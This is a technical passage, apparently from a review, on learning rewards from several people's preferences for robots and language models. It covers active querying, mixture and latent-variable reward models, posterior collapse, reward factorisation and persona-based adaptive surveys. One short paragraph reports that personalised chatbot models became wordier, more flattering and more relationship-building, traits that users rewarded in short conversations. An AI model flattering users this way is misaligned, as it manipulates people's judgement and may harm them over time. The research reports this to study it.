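The third measure is based on behaviour. For each learned reward, Myers and colleagues train a policy in simulation with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. They then score the policy's behaviour by the true reward of the matching mode. Harmless errors in the learned reward, such as a weight of 3 instead of 2, do not affect this score. Like the squared error, it weights every mode equally, so failing a rare expert lowers the score as much as failing a common one.

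But the measure requires a simulator and the true rewards, and it assumes that each expert gets the policy meant for them. It can also be insensitive to the quality of the reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five methods of learning a single reward with a neural network. The methods differed markedly in log-likelihood, but the policies trained on their rewards performed about equally well.

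Those policies learned from fixed sets of recorded trajectories. If the recordings show only expert behaviour, a policy can succeed by imitating it, largely regardless of the reward. Zhou and Biyik therefore trained two more policies for comparison, one on the true reward and one with every reward set to zero. If these two performed equally well on a task, that task could not show whether a learned reward was good.

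### Learning curves

With enough queries, random selection should catch up with active selection, so comparing only the final scores could hide the benefit of active selection. Myers and colleagues therefore measure the area under the learning curve, which adds up the score after each query. A method that learns faster at first can score higher on this measure even if both methods perform equally well by the end.

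The percentage of queries saved is easier to interpret. If random selection needs 15 queries to reach a certain score and active selection needs 10, active selection has saved a third of the queries. However, this percentage depends on where the experiment stops. Saving a third of 15 queries doesn't imply that active selection would save 50 queries out of 150.

### Simulated pairs of experts

Myers and colleagues compared information gain with random selection and volume removal on two tasks. In LunarLander, a simple computer game, a spacecraft fires its engines to land on a pad. The researchers drew ten reward functions at random, trained a policy on each and recorded 100 trajectories per policy. They described each of these 1,000 trajectories with eight features, including the final distance from the pad, the path length and the time until the craft landed or crashed. The other task used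 the Fetch robot's 351 trajectories and 13 features.

The experiments included 75 simulated pairs of experts for each task, with weights and shares drawn from the same prior that the system used. Each query consisted of six trajectories to rank.

| Information gain compared with the other methods | LunarLander | Fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Queries saved against random selection | about 35% | about 25% |
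| Queries saved against volume removal | about 60% | about 25% |
| Area under the log-likelihood curve | better (p < 0.005) | better (p < 0.005) |
| Area under the squared-error curve | better (p < 0.005) | no significant difference |

The savings are based on the final log-likelihood. Over 15 queries, a saving of 35% means information gain needed about 10 queries to match random selection, and a saving of 60% means it needed about 6 to match volume removal.

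Myers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the squared-error difference on Fetch was not significant. The set of trajectories is small, and almost all of them have the lowest or highest possible value for some features, which makes learning easier for every method. The shelf weights may also have contributed, because no ranking can remove all of their error, and the remainder adds noise to the comparison.

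The conditions favoured the system because the experts answered exactly as its model assumes and its prior was correct. However, the rarer expert in each pair often gave very few answers. With two modes and a uniform prior on the shares, the smaller share averages 25%, or fewer than four of the 15 rankings. In one pair out of five, it is below 10%, or fewer than two rankings on average.

The policy test also used 75 simulated pairs (150 reward functions), all in LunarLander. It compared information gain only with random selection, because volume removal had already done worse than random. The standard errors were large because the best achievable reward differs greatly between reward functions. A paired test, which avoids this problem by comparing the two methods on the same reward functions, showed a significant advantage for information gain (p < 0.05). This is useful evidence because better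 predictions don't guarantee better behaviour.

### Five modes

Another simulation used 250 sets of five experts, although six-item rankings do not meet the proven condition for recovering five modes. Each of its 1,110 artificial trajectories had three features drawn from normal distributions centred on zero. The variance was 1 for ten trajectories, 0.1 for another 100, and 0.01 for the remaining 1,000. Information gain outperformed the other two methods by a wide margin in both squared error and log-likelihood.

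The choice of trajectories probably accounts for much of that margin. A random query of six trajectories has a 53% chance of coming entirely from the 1,000 tightly packed ones. Two of these typically differ in reward by about 0.25, so an expert would prefer the better one only about 56% of the time. Only about 5% of random queries include any of the ten most widely spread trajectories. Volume removal has a different problem here, because it favours near-duplicates.

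Myers and colleagues say that this kind of structure is common in robotics. If so, much of the benefit of active selection may come from avoiding near-duplicates. A rule that needs less computation, such as choosing trajectories whose features are far apart, might provide part of this benefit, but the researchers did not test one.

### User studies

The two user studies compared selecting queries by information gain with selecting them at random. Both used rankings of six trajectories and a two-mode model. The system collected 15 rankings with each method, in mixed order, and the researchers then measured log-likelihood on 10 more random queries.

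In the LunarLander study, 24 people each answered all 40 queries. Before each query, they saw an instruction either to land softly on the pad (with probability 0.6) or to stay in the air as long as possible (0.4). The system did not know which instruction they had seen. Learning was significantly faster with information gain than with random selection, as measured by the area under the curve (p < 0.05). Information gain reached random selection's final score after 9 or 10 queries, about 35% fewer than random selection used.

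For the Fetch study, the researchers recorded the real robot's 351 trajectories as short videos so that people could take part online during the pandemic. The 26 participants worked in 13 pairs. The system sent each query to one member of the pair with probability 0.6 and to the other with probability 0.4. Before ranking trajectories, participants read about the three shelves and stated their preferences among them on a form.

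Information gain again performed better over the whole curve (p < 0.05), but most of the advantage came early, and the two methods had similar scores by the end. It needed about 10% fewer queries, a reduction of one to two out of 15. Myers and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to an easier task, in which the trajectories differ in only a few ways.

### Did the learned modes match people?

These studies show that choosing queries by information gain helps a two-mode model predict people's rankings sooner. They provide much weaker evidence that the model recovered what different people want.

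In the LunarLander study, each person supplied both modes by following instructions for two clearly different goals, so the study didn't test disagreement between people. Real disagreements may be subtler, and people may express their own preferences less consistently than they follow instructions. The Fetch participants did express their own preferences, but Myers and colleagues do not report how many of the 13 pairs disagreed about the shelves. This matters because a two-mode model has no disagreement to recover when both people want the same thing.

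The researchers could not calculate the squared error in either study, because nobody knows a person's true weights. The only remaining measure was log-likelihood, which can improve even if neither mode corresponds to a person or an instruction. For example, one mode might represent careful answers and the other careless ones.

Both studies collected data that would have allowed a more direct check. In LunarLander, the researchers knew which instruction each ranking was based on. They could have calculated which learned mode was more likely to have produced each ranking and counted how often the modes matched the instructions. In the Fetch study, they could have compared each mode's preferred shelf with the participants' forms. Neither the paper nor Bıyık's dissertation, which presents the same studies, includes such a check.

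It would also have been useful to compare the mixture with rewards learned from identified users. The Fetch system could easily have recorded which member of the pair gave each ranking and learned a separate reward for each, from about nine and six rankings. If the mixture performed nearly as well without those identities, that would be good evidence that it had separated the two people.

### Crowd labels

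Zhou and Biyik report a less encouraging result from a larger crowd. Their methods learn one neural-network reward from pairwise comparisons and assume a single annotator. The main experiments covered 12 simulated control tasks, such as running, twirling a pen and navigating a maze, with 60 queries per task. The synthetic answers came from one true reward, and roughly 5% to 15% of them were wrong.

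On those synthetic answers, choosing queries by information gain significantly improved the area under the log-likelihood curve for three of the five methods. An ensemble of five separately trained networks improved the most. Zhou and Biyik's method improved slightly, but not significantly (p = 0.077), and the fifth method did slightly worse with active selection.

A later experiment replaced the synthetic answers with labels from *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform and collection of datasets with feedback from crowd workers who watched recorded behaviour. None of the five methods predicted these labels well, and none did better with active selection than with random selection.

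Zhou and Biyik think the likely reason is that the crowd's preferences had several modes, which their models could not represent. Testing on random comparisons could make this problem worse, because random selection trained each model on the same kind of comparisons it was tested on. This matters little when one reward can explain all the answers. When the answers reflect several rewards, however, the single reward fitted to them depends on which questions the system asks. An active learner may therefore learn a compromise that fits the answers to its own questions but predicts the answers to random ones less well.

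However, the experiment doesn't establish that disagreement was the cause. Crowd workers may have made more mistakes than the synthetic annotator. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites an earlier study in which people's error rates ranged from 12% to 37%. Zhou and Biyik also used only five runs per task for the crowd labels, compared with 12 in the main experiments, so a small benefit would have been harder to detect.

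The result is compatible with the user studies by Myers and colleagues, where the model did allow for two modes and active selection helped. But the experiments also differ in the number of annotators, the form of the reward and the type of question. A direct test would be to fit a mixture and a single reward to preferences from the same crowd, with each model choosing its own queries. Dubey and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but only with simulated preferences.

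### Other tests with people

Research on active learning from several people rarely uses real participants. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) combined active queries with estimates of each trainer's reliability, but a previously trained program supplied the feedback. Chhan and colleagues showed that their method could detect a minority with different goals in simulated crowds of 7 to 15 users. Both studies assume that one goal is correct, or at least that a majority shares it.

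*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) tested active queries with 193 people recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. The questions concerned policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients, and the system learned each person's preferences separately. At the end, participants chose between two recommended policies, one based on active queries and one on random queries. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the policy from the active queries and 61 chose the other. This kind of test doesn't require knowing the true weights, and it measures whether the recommendation is good for the person who receives it.

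Of the 193 participants, 128 gave a set of answers to the active queries that nobody else gave. Two people with the same reward function can easily answer a close question differently, so this doesn't mean the group had 128 modes. The researchers also point out that people with different answers may still receive the same recommendation.

The largest test of whether individual differences matter to users was done with language models. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier dataset of 68,371 ratings by 1,500 people to train two models, one on everyone's pooled preferences and another that also learned a separate adjustment for each person. Two years after the original ratings, 530 of those people, from 52 countries, returned to talk to both models and two others without knowing which was which.

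Participants preferred both trained models to a generic one and to one that received a description of the user. But the personalised model was only marginally better than the pooled one. This might mean that people's preferences about chatbots differ less than expected. But the original data also had only about 46 ratings per person, and preferences may have changed in two years. Kirk and colleagues also note that a pooled model can learn which preferences tend to go with which kinds of prompts, so it may adapt to users without identifying them. This isn't possible when a robot shows everyone the same shelves.

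People's direct judgements also have limitations. The trained models were wordier, more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the traits could be harmful over time.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with a language model simulating each participant. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in much the same order as the real ones. But they predicted a participant's individual judgements far less accurately than the participant's own repeated judgements did, and they differed from one another much less than the real participants did. Such simulations could therefore overstate or understate how useful a method for handling disagreement would be with real people.

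## Neural reward models for diverse users

A linear reward depends on a designer's list of features, and nobody can write such a list for chatbot responses. A neural network can learn its own features from raw trajectories or text. To represent users who disagree, it also needs either some information about the user or several outputs to choose from.

In variational preference learning, Poddar and colleagues give the reward model a latent vector z, a list of numbers that the system infers from a person's answers. The reward becomes r(s, z), where s is the item to score, such as a position in a maze or a chatbot response. Each value of z gives a different reward function, so the designer doesn't have to choose the number of modes, and the model can represent small differences between people as well as large ones.

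### From answers to a vector

Training requires several comparisons that the system knows came from the same person, because linked answers show which preferences go together. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick a user and a set D of that user's comparisons.
2. Feed D into an encoder, a network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in z. These define a bell-shaped distribution, q(z | D).
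3. Draw a z from this distribution and give it to the reward network, along with two items A and B that the user has compared.
4. Compute the Bradley-Terry probability of the user's answer y, and adjust both networks to increase the training objective.

The objective, averaged over users, is

E[ log P(y | A, B, z) ] − β × KL( q(z | D) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is high when the inferred z helps to predict the user's choices. The second penalises the inferred distribution of z for differing from the prior p(z), the distribution before any answers, and β sets the size of this penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising individual users and keeps the distribution wide when the answers reveal little.

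Once the model is trained, a new user answers a few questions, and the encoder computes their distribution over z in a single pass, without running Markov chains. A policy that takes z as input can then adapt to that user, provided the rewards are on a common scale. In simulated control tasks, the method worked with ten possible goals in a maze and with 100 users who each ranked five places to put a bowl.

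### Choosing questions about z

Because the encoder outputs a distribution over z, the system can look for the questions that would narrow it most. Poddar and colleagues draw random batches of two to eight comparisons from the data and run every possible set of answers through the encoder, up to 2⁸ = 256 sets per batch. They keep the batch with the highest information gain about z. In simulated control, policies based on the chosen questions performed as well as those based on twice as many random questions. The difference is larger in the paper's appendix, where about two chosen questions matched about eight random ones.

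The system runs this search once, after training, and then asks every new user the same questions. Scoring the questions together keeps the system from rejecting a first question just because it looks worthless on its own, but the system cannot choose later questions based on earlier answers. The calculation also treats all sets of answers as equally likely, which can overrate questions that most people answer the same way. If 98% of people give the same answer to a question, it provides at most 0.14 bits of information on average, but the calculation could score it as high as 1 bit.

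The system also searches a much smaller space than methods that actively learn a whole neural reward. Zhou and Biyik choose queries that are informative about the network's parameters, so they need a distribution over those parameters. Here the trained network stays fixed and the system estimates only z, which had 8 to 32 dimensions in the control tasks.

### Early results with language models

Poddar and colleagues tested variational preference learning on language models using UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They simulated one user who always preferred the more helpful response and another who always preferred the more honest one, and kept only the roughly 4,000 pairs on which these users disagreed. A single reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 49.84% of the users' choices correctly. Variational preference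 learning, which also received eight of the user's other choices, predicted 74.75%. With the larger Llama 2 7B, the figures were 47.17% and 76.41%.

The single reward's score follows from the design of the dataset, because the two users always disagree and any ranking it gives can match only one of them. The test therefore shows that the encoder can tell two opposed users apart, but not how much personalisation would help people who agree about most things. When the researchers simulated four users who agreed on some of the pairs, the gap was smaller, with the single reward at 53.48% and the model with the encoder at 61.49%.

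Even with a perfect z, accuracy would have been below 100%, because the model also has to judge which response is more helpful or honest. In a separate test with one simulated user, who valued honesty, both methods scored about 77%. Most of the remaining errors in the two-user test therefore probably came from judging the responses rather than identifying the user.

The researchers set β to zero for the UltraFeedback tests, which removed the penalty. Without it, nothing makes the spread of z reflect the system's uncertainty, so the spread would be a poor basis for choosing the next question. They tested active querying only on the control tasks, where training included the penalty.

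### When the model ignores z

During training, the encoder can also learn to give everyone the same distribution while the reward network learns to ignore z, which leaves a single reward for all users. This failure, called posterior collapse, is familiar from variational autoencoders, on which the method is based. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, were the first to report it in preference learning.

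In the L-M-R example, the objective can favour collapse. Knowing which expert is answering raises the average log-probability of a choice between L and R by 0.58, but if z identifies the expert, the average KL divergence is at least 0.67. With β = 1 and one predicted answer per encoded user, the objective is therefore higher if the model ignores z. Lowering β or predicting more answers from each encoding makes z worth using.

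Lowering β does not reliably prevent collapse. Kim and Kim tried values between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. On UltraFeedback data with four types of user, variational preference learning collapsed at every value. With two types, it collapsed at the lowest value but not at the higher ones, so the penalty is unlikely to be the main cause. Kim and Kim suggest two other causes. First, preferences about text are noisy and hard to compress, so z is unreliable early in training and the reward network learns to ignore it. Second, the reward network receives the full prompt and response, from which it can predict many answers without information about the user.

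To diagnose collapse, they reverse all of a user's answers to create a fictitious user with opposite preferences. A working encoder should give the two users different distributions. They tried this on a simple pet dataset in which two types of user disagree only about cats and dogs. With Llama 3.2 3B, reversing the answers changed the mean from μ to roughly −μ and left the variance almost unchanged. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, neither the mean nor the variance changed, and accuracy was 75.3% instead of 99.7%.

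Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning, trains the encoder to produce this mirror image. It adds a small multiple of the following penalty to the loss:

½ × (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½ × (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here μ and ℓ are the means and log-variances for the real user, μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the fictitious one, and η sets the weight of the second part. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, so the penalty is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction.

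The method also passes z through a normalising flow, a series of learned transformations that let the distribution of z take shapes other than a bell curve. This matters when a user's answers are consistent with very different preferences. In the L-M-R example, someone who picks R over M has a 92% chance of being the +2 expert and an 8% chance of being the −2 expert. A bell curve has only one peak, so it cannot represent two separate ones. Finally, the reward network uses z to rescale its features of each response instead of treating z as another input.

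The table shows results with Llama 3.1 8B. "Active" is the percentage of the dimensions of z whose mean varies noticeably between users.

| Method | Accuracy, two types | Active | Accuracy, four types | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
| Variational preference learning | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

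With two types of user, z varied in 91% of its dimensions under the original method, but accuracy was no better than with a single reward, so variation in z does not necessarily make it useful. These accuracies are not comparable with the 74.75% from 2024 because the new two-type dataset is much larger and its users must have agreed on some pairs for a single reward to reach 62.6%.

The flow and the mirror penalty worked best together. On the four-type data, adding the flow alone raised accuracy to 59.1%, and adding both raised it to 62.1%. Without the flow, the model still collapsed even with the mirror penalty and the rescaling. The method also needs enough answers from each user. With two to four comparisons per user instead of up to eight, and with the smaller Llama model, it scored 58.1%, compared with 56.9% for a single reward.

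In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) found that collapse also occurs outside language, in simulated control tasks with large state spaces and long trajectories.

### Real survey answers

The users in all these experiments were simulated. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, trained a similar encoder, with a swap-guided penalty, on real people's answers to the World Values Survey. The 5,652 respondents, from the United States and Britain, each answered about 130 questions on topics such as religion, politics and trust. The model predicted a person's held-out answers 8.7 percentage points more accurately with that person's z than with somebody else's. If z had collapsed, swapping it would have made no difference. On a second survey, about science, medicine and general beliefs about the world, the benefit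 was small for every method they tested.

VISTA also chooses its questions one at a time, updating z after each answer. It scores a question by how much the answer would reveal about the answers it needs to predict. It stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the best first question's score. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the accuracy gain from a person's full set of answers. Standard adaptive testing kept at most 42%. This is encouraging evidence that a few well-chosen questions can locate a real person in a learned space of preferences, although a survey answer is a simpler judgement than a comparison of two robot trajectories.

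### Separate rewards from anonymous pairs

An encoder of this kind cannot learn from anonymous answers, because it needs several answers from the same person. Shen and colleagues instead use a mixture with a fixed number of rewards, K, but let the shares depend on the prompt x:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_k f_k(x) × σ( r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B) )

MiCRo uses only the prompt, the two responses and the choice. It learns K reward functions, each a separate output or "head" on top of a frozen language model, and a small network that computes the shares f_k(x). An extra term in the loss favours equal shares, so that no single head dominates.

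Letting the shares vary by prompt can stop opposite preferences from cancelling, as they did in the coin-flip example. Suppose accuracy and creativity always favour opposite responses, but accuracy decides 80% of comparisons about software and creativity decides 80% of comparisons about stories. The results then differ by prompt. This alone doesn't prove that there are two rewards, since a single reward can also favour accuracy for software and creativity for stories.

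Shen and colleagues tested whether the heads could recover known criteria. They used two datasets in which each comparison is based on one criterion, such as clarity, humour or factual accuracy, and removed the criterion labels before training. With the best head for each criterion, average accuracy was 92.1% on the dataset with nine criteria and 81.1% on the one with five, compared with 65.9% and 76.3% for a single reward. But the comparison favours the mixture, because the researchers used the test answers to pick the best head for each criterion, and the first dataset has only 53 to 104 test pairs per criterion.

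A deployed system would have to choose the heads without seeing those answers. In MiCRo's second stage, the system receives a written description of what the user wants and uses 50 labelled examples per criterion to learn how much weight to give each head. Accuracy was then 82.2% on the first dataset and 78.3% on the second, still better than a single reward but only slightly on the second.

The scores of individual heads on the nine-criterion dataset show what they learned:

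| | Clarity | Scientific rigour | Factual accuracy | Creativity | Storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 47% | 33% | 42% | 68% | 84% |
| Head 4 | 100% | 95% | 96% | 33% | 35% |
| Head 8 | 28% | 21% | 31% | 90% | 88% |
| Head 9 | 92% | 89% | 87% | 46% | 51% |

Two other heads closely resemble head 4, and five others broadly resemble head 8. The ten heads therefore mostly capture a single division, between precise and creative responses. The heads also do not correspond to groups of people. The same person might want precision for one task and creativity for another, and the training data do not show who gave which answers.

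*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) fits the same kind of mixture with a version of expectation-maximisation, training a separate language-model policy for each mode directly from the comparisons. The modes' shares can be constant or depend on the prompt, and the model can also use information about the user if available.

Kalra and colleagues developed P3L for robots. It first learns to summarise each trajectory as a vector, without using any preferences. For every comparison, it subtracts the rejected trajectory's vector from the preferred one's, then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. A new user's reward is a weighted sum of the directions, with more weight on those that better predict the user's answers. The user can answer any number of questions, whereas the control version of variational preference learning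 requires a fixed number.

The crowd's answers affect P3L's directions only through the average difference, because reversing an answer changes the sign of the difference but not its contribution to the spread around zero. If two equally large groups want opposite things, that average is zero, and the method would find the same directions without knowing which trajectories people preferred. The system then learns about preferences almost entirely from the new user's answers.

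### Several networks, one reward

*PrefMoE* resembles these mixtures but learns only one reward. In it, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, learn robot rewards from comparisons by up to 100 crowd workers, without using any record of who gave each answer. The model has four component networks, which the paper calls "experts". Another network examines the trajectory ξ and computes a weight g_k for each component, and the final reward is

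R(ξ) = Σ_k g_k(ξ) × R_k(ξ)

PrefMoE averages the rewards into R and then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to R, whereas MiCRo calculates a choice probability for each reward and averages the probabilities. PrefMoE therefore gives each trajectory the same score for every user, so it has the same limits as any other single reward.

PrefMoE can still learn a better single reward. On six simulated locomotion tasks, policies trained on its reward averaged 84.3, compared with 77.4 when the model had only one component. On five manipulation tasks, the average success rates were close, at 74.6% and 73.4%. In the locomotion tasks, the extra components made almost no difference with 10 annotators but helped substantially with 100, even though the number of comparisons was the same. This suggests that they help the model learn from conflicting answers. However, four components have more parameters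 than one, and Yuan and colleagues did not test a single network of equal size.

The benchmarks also score policies on the task's standard objective, such as running forward without falling. A higher score means the model inferred a better common goal from conflicting answers, but it doesn't show whether annotators who wanted something else were satisfied. Yuan and colleagues suggest that, in a hopping task, one component specialised in stability and another in forward progress. They did not check the components against individual annotators' choices, and the weights depend on the trajectory, so a component cannot represent a particular person or group.

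### Questions after training

Swap-guided preference learning, MiCRo, PrefMoE and the mixture of language-model policies all learn from fixed data. Variational preference learning, VISTA and P3L can query a new user, but only after training on a fixed dataset. If nobody in that dataset cared about a noisy robot arm, the model may have no value of z that represents someone who does, and even well-chosen queries would not reveal that preference. Myers and colleagues' method instead uses its queries to discover the modes themselves.

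## Choosing questions for a new user

A system that has already learned a range of rewards from many people only has to find where a new user fits in that range, and a few well-chosen questions may be enough.

If the system already knows the weights and shares of the two L-M-R experts, and a new person picks R over L, the probability that this person has the +2 reward rises from 0.6 to 0.988. The same comparison provided very little information when the system had to discover the modes from anonymous answers, but here all the answers come from one person with one reward, so opposite preferences don't cancel out.

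Matching a new user to one of two known modes also requires estimating only a single probability, instead of the 27 numbers needed to learn two modes of the banana task from scratch. The difficult part is then learning the modes in the first stage, which usually requires answers from many people and a record of who gave each one.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a simple way to choose questions for a new user. The system starts by treating the user as equally likely to resemble any person in the training data. It asks the user to make the comparisons with the highest information gain about whom they resemble, then predicts the user's choices from the recorded choices of similar people.

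### Shared rewards, personal weights

A newcomer may also fall somewhere between the people in the training data. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same J base rewards:

r_i(x, y) = Σ_j λ_ij × φ_j(x, y)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, φ_j is a base reward, and λ_ij is the weight user i gives it. This is the linear reward used in robotics, except that a neural network learns the features.

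The first stage needs pairs of responses that several identified users have compared. The system arranges their answers in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table with a few underlying patterns, provides a first estimate of the weights and base rewards. Training then adjusts both to make the observed answers more probable. Without the first estimate, the results varied much more between runs, because the weights and base rewards are multiplied together and training can get stuck in poor solutions.

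The base rewards are not unique. Doubling one and halving everyone's weight on it leaves everyone's reward the same, and so does mixing the base rewards and adjusting the weights to compensate. This doesn't affect predictions, but a base reward need not match a recognisable criterion such as politeness.

For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed and the system estimates only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no poor local solutions. To choose a comparison, the system looks for the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain. If d is the list of differences in the base rewards between two responses, the score is

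√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = βI + Σ_s p_s(1 − p_s) d_s d_sᵀ

The sum runs over the earlier questions s, and p_s is the predicted probability of one of the two answers. I is the identity matrix, and β sets how strongly the fit pulls the weights towards zero. H is large in directions that earlier questions have covered well.

For example, suppose there are two base rewards and β = 0.02. The user has answered four questions whose responses differed only in the first base reward, by 1. The answers split evenly, so the estimated weight is zero. H is then 4 × 0.25 + 0.02 = 1.02 in the first direction and 0.02 in the second. Another question about the first base reward scores 0.99 and one about the second scores 7.07, so the system asks about the second. Unlike information gain, this score doesn't penalise questions with predictable answers.

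The system can also write its own questions. It finds the direction with the most uncertainty and steers a language model towards two responses at opposite ends of that direction.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. GPT-4o simulated the users in these tests. One dataset had 84 users, each with two preferred traits, such as concise and formal. The other was based on profiles of the 1,500 participants in PRISM, the ratings dataset that Kirk and colleagues used. GPT-4o supplied the preferences there too, because the participants had not rated the same responses.

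With fewer than 10 answers from a new user, the method predicted choices 10% to 15% better than a single reward. A separate reward model for each user needed more than 500 comparisons to perform well. On the 84-user dataset, variational preference learning scored 78% after five answers and 80% after 20, while reward factorisation rose from 77% to 85%. PAL, which scores responses by their distance from a user's ideal point, reached 61%. The paper describes these figures both as a measure of prediction and as win rates, so their meaning is unclear.

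These results may overstate how well the method works, because it assumes a simple structure that fits users who care about two traits from a short list but may not fit real preferences.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard or MIT, but broke down the results for only 25. Each volunteer answered 15 chosen comparisons and then judged 15 more pairs, each with a default GPT-4o response and a version revised to suit that volunteer. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

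Base rewards learned from simulated users helped with real ones, which is encouraging. But the study had no control in which volunteers saw revisions meant for an average user or for somebody else, so we can't tell whether they liked some of the revisions for reasons they all shared. The study also didn't test randomly chosen questions, so the evidence that active selection reduces the number of questions needed comes only from simulated users.

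### When five answers are too few

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) independently proposed the same linear form. Their system learns the features from answers tagged with a rater ID, then freezes them and fits a new user's weights by logistic regression. It chooses the new user's comparisons at random.

The main tests used 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and its proportion of adverbs. Each simulated user liked or disliked each property and always answered accordingly. The system was not given these properties and instead learned 32 features of its own from 60 training raters. The table shows how well it then predicted the choices of 500 new users.

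| Answers from each new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

A single reward function for everyone scored 62.6% without asking the new users anything, so personalisation made predictions worse when it had five answers or fewer. Better questions might have reduced the number of answers needed for personalisation to help, but inconsistent answers from real people would probably increase it.

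The features have to come from a model that distinguishes between raters. When Barreto and colleagues instead fitted personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model, accuracy with 10 answers was 62.9%, about the same as with no personalisation.

They also analysed how many raters the first stage needs. With m raters who give n answers each, the main term in their bound on the gap between training error and error on new people is proportional to

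√[ (V_within / n + V_between) / m ]

V_within measures how much the model's error varies between one person's answers, and V_between how much the average error varies between people. More answers per rater shrink only the V_within term, so the V_between term remains even with unlimited answers from a few raters. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest when every answer comes from a different rater. Asking each rater only one question is impractical because one comparison reveals too little about a rater's weights, but the bound is still a good reason to recruit more raters instead of asking the same ones more questions.

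A second test used existing reward models in place of users. Each had learned from many people's preferences, so it represented a group's average taste. Given 50 answers from a reward model that was not used in training, the method matched or beat a single reward in most cases. Reward models are closer to real preferences than a list of liked properties, but averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals.

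Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, used ratings by real people and tried to make the first few answers more useful by learning starting weights that are easy to adapt. During training, their system adjusts the starting weights to fit some of a user's answers, tests the result on that user's other answers, and changes both the starting weights and the base rewards to improve the test score.

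On new PRISM users, this method was 64.9% accurate, compared with 64.2% for a single reward. Without the learned starting weights, its accuracy fell to 63.1%. Variational preference learning was 64.0% accurate, also no better than a single reward. The method's improvement over a single reward was somewhat larger for people who compared summaries of Reddit posts, at 69.0% against 67.8%. These gains are far smaller than those with simulated users. However, the system could only use comparisons people had already made, so the experiment doesn't show how much well-chosen questions would have helped.

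### A fixed list of types

Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, use a list of 2,058 types instead of continuous weights. Each type is a "persona" based on one real American's answers to more than 500 questions. For every question the system might ask, GPT-5-mini estimates the probability that each persona would give each possible answer. Since the list is finite, the system can calculate the posterior exactly, without Markov chains. After each answer, it multiplies each type's probability by the chance that the type would give that answer, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The following example, with three types and invented numbers, shows the update after a newcomer agrees with a statement.

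| Type | Probability before | Chance of agreeing | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.763 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.203 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.034 |

The products add up to 0.59, and dividing each by 0.59 gives the last column. If the three types have probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 of agreeing with a second statement, the predicted chance that the newcomer agrees with it falls from 0.43 to 0.32.

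The system picks the question that should leave the least uncertainty about the answers it needs to predict. Wang and colleagues used about 70,000 respondents to the World Values Survey to learn how common each type was, then tested the system on the recorded answers of 17,692 others. The task was to predict five answers by asking up to 86 other questions. The table shows the log loss. Lower is better, and guessing scores 1.386.

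| Questions asked | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen using earlier answers | 1.019 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Same chosen list for everyone | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Random | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.015 | 1.010 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Adapting the questions to each person worked best at first, but by 15 questions a fixed list was better. Asking 20 questions from that list led to better predictions than asking all 86. For synthetic users drawn from the personas, however, adaptive questions worked best and asking more always helped. Wang and colleagues conclude that real people don't quite match any persona. The adaptive method can settle on the wrong types early and then choose questions based on that mistake, while a fixed list keeps covering other possibilities.

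These differences are all small. The geometric mean probability of the correct answer was 35.6% after five random questions, 36.1% after five adaptive ones, and 37.6% after the best fixed list. Recorded answers are good evidence about real preferences, but they can't show whether people would answer differently if the questions came in another order.

Making the types overconfident harms predictions much more than reducing their number. When the researchers replaced each persona's probabilities with its most likely answer plus 10% noise, predictions after 20 adaptive questions were worse than guessing. Merging the types into 200 groups had almost no effect.

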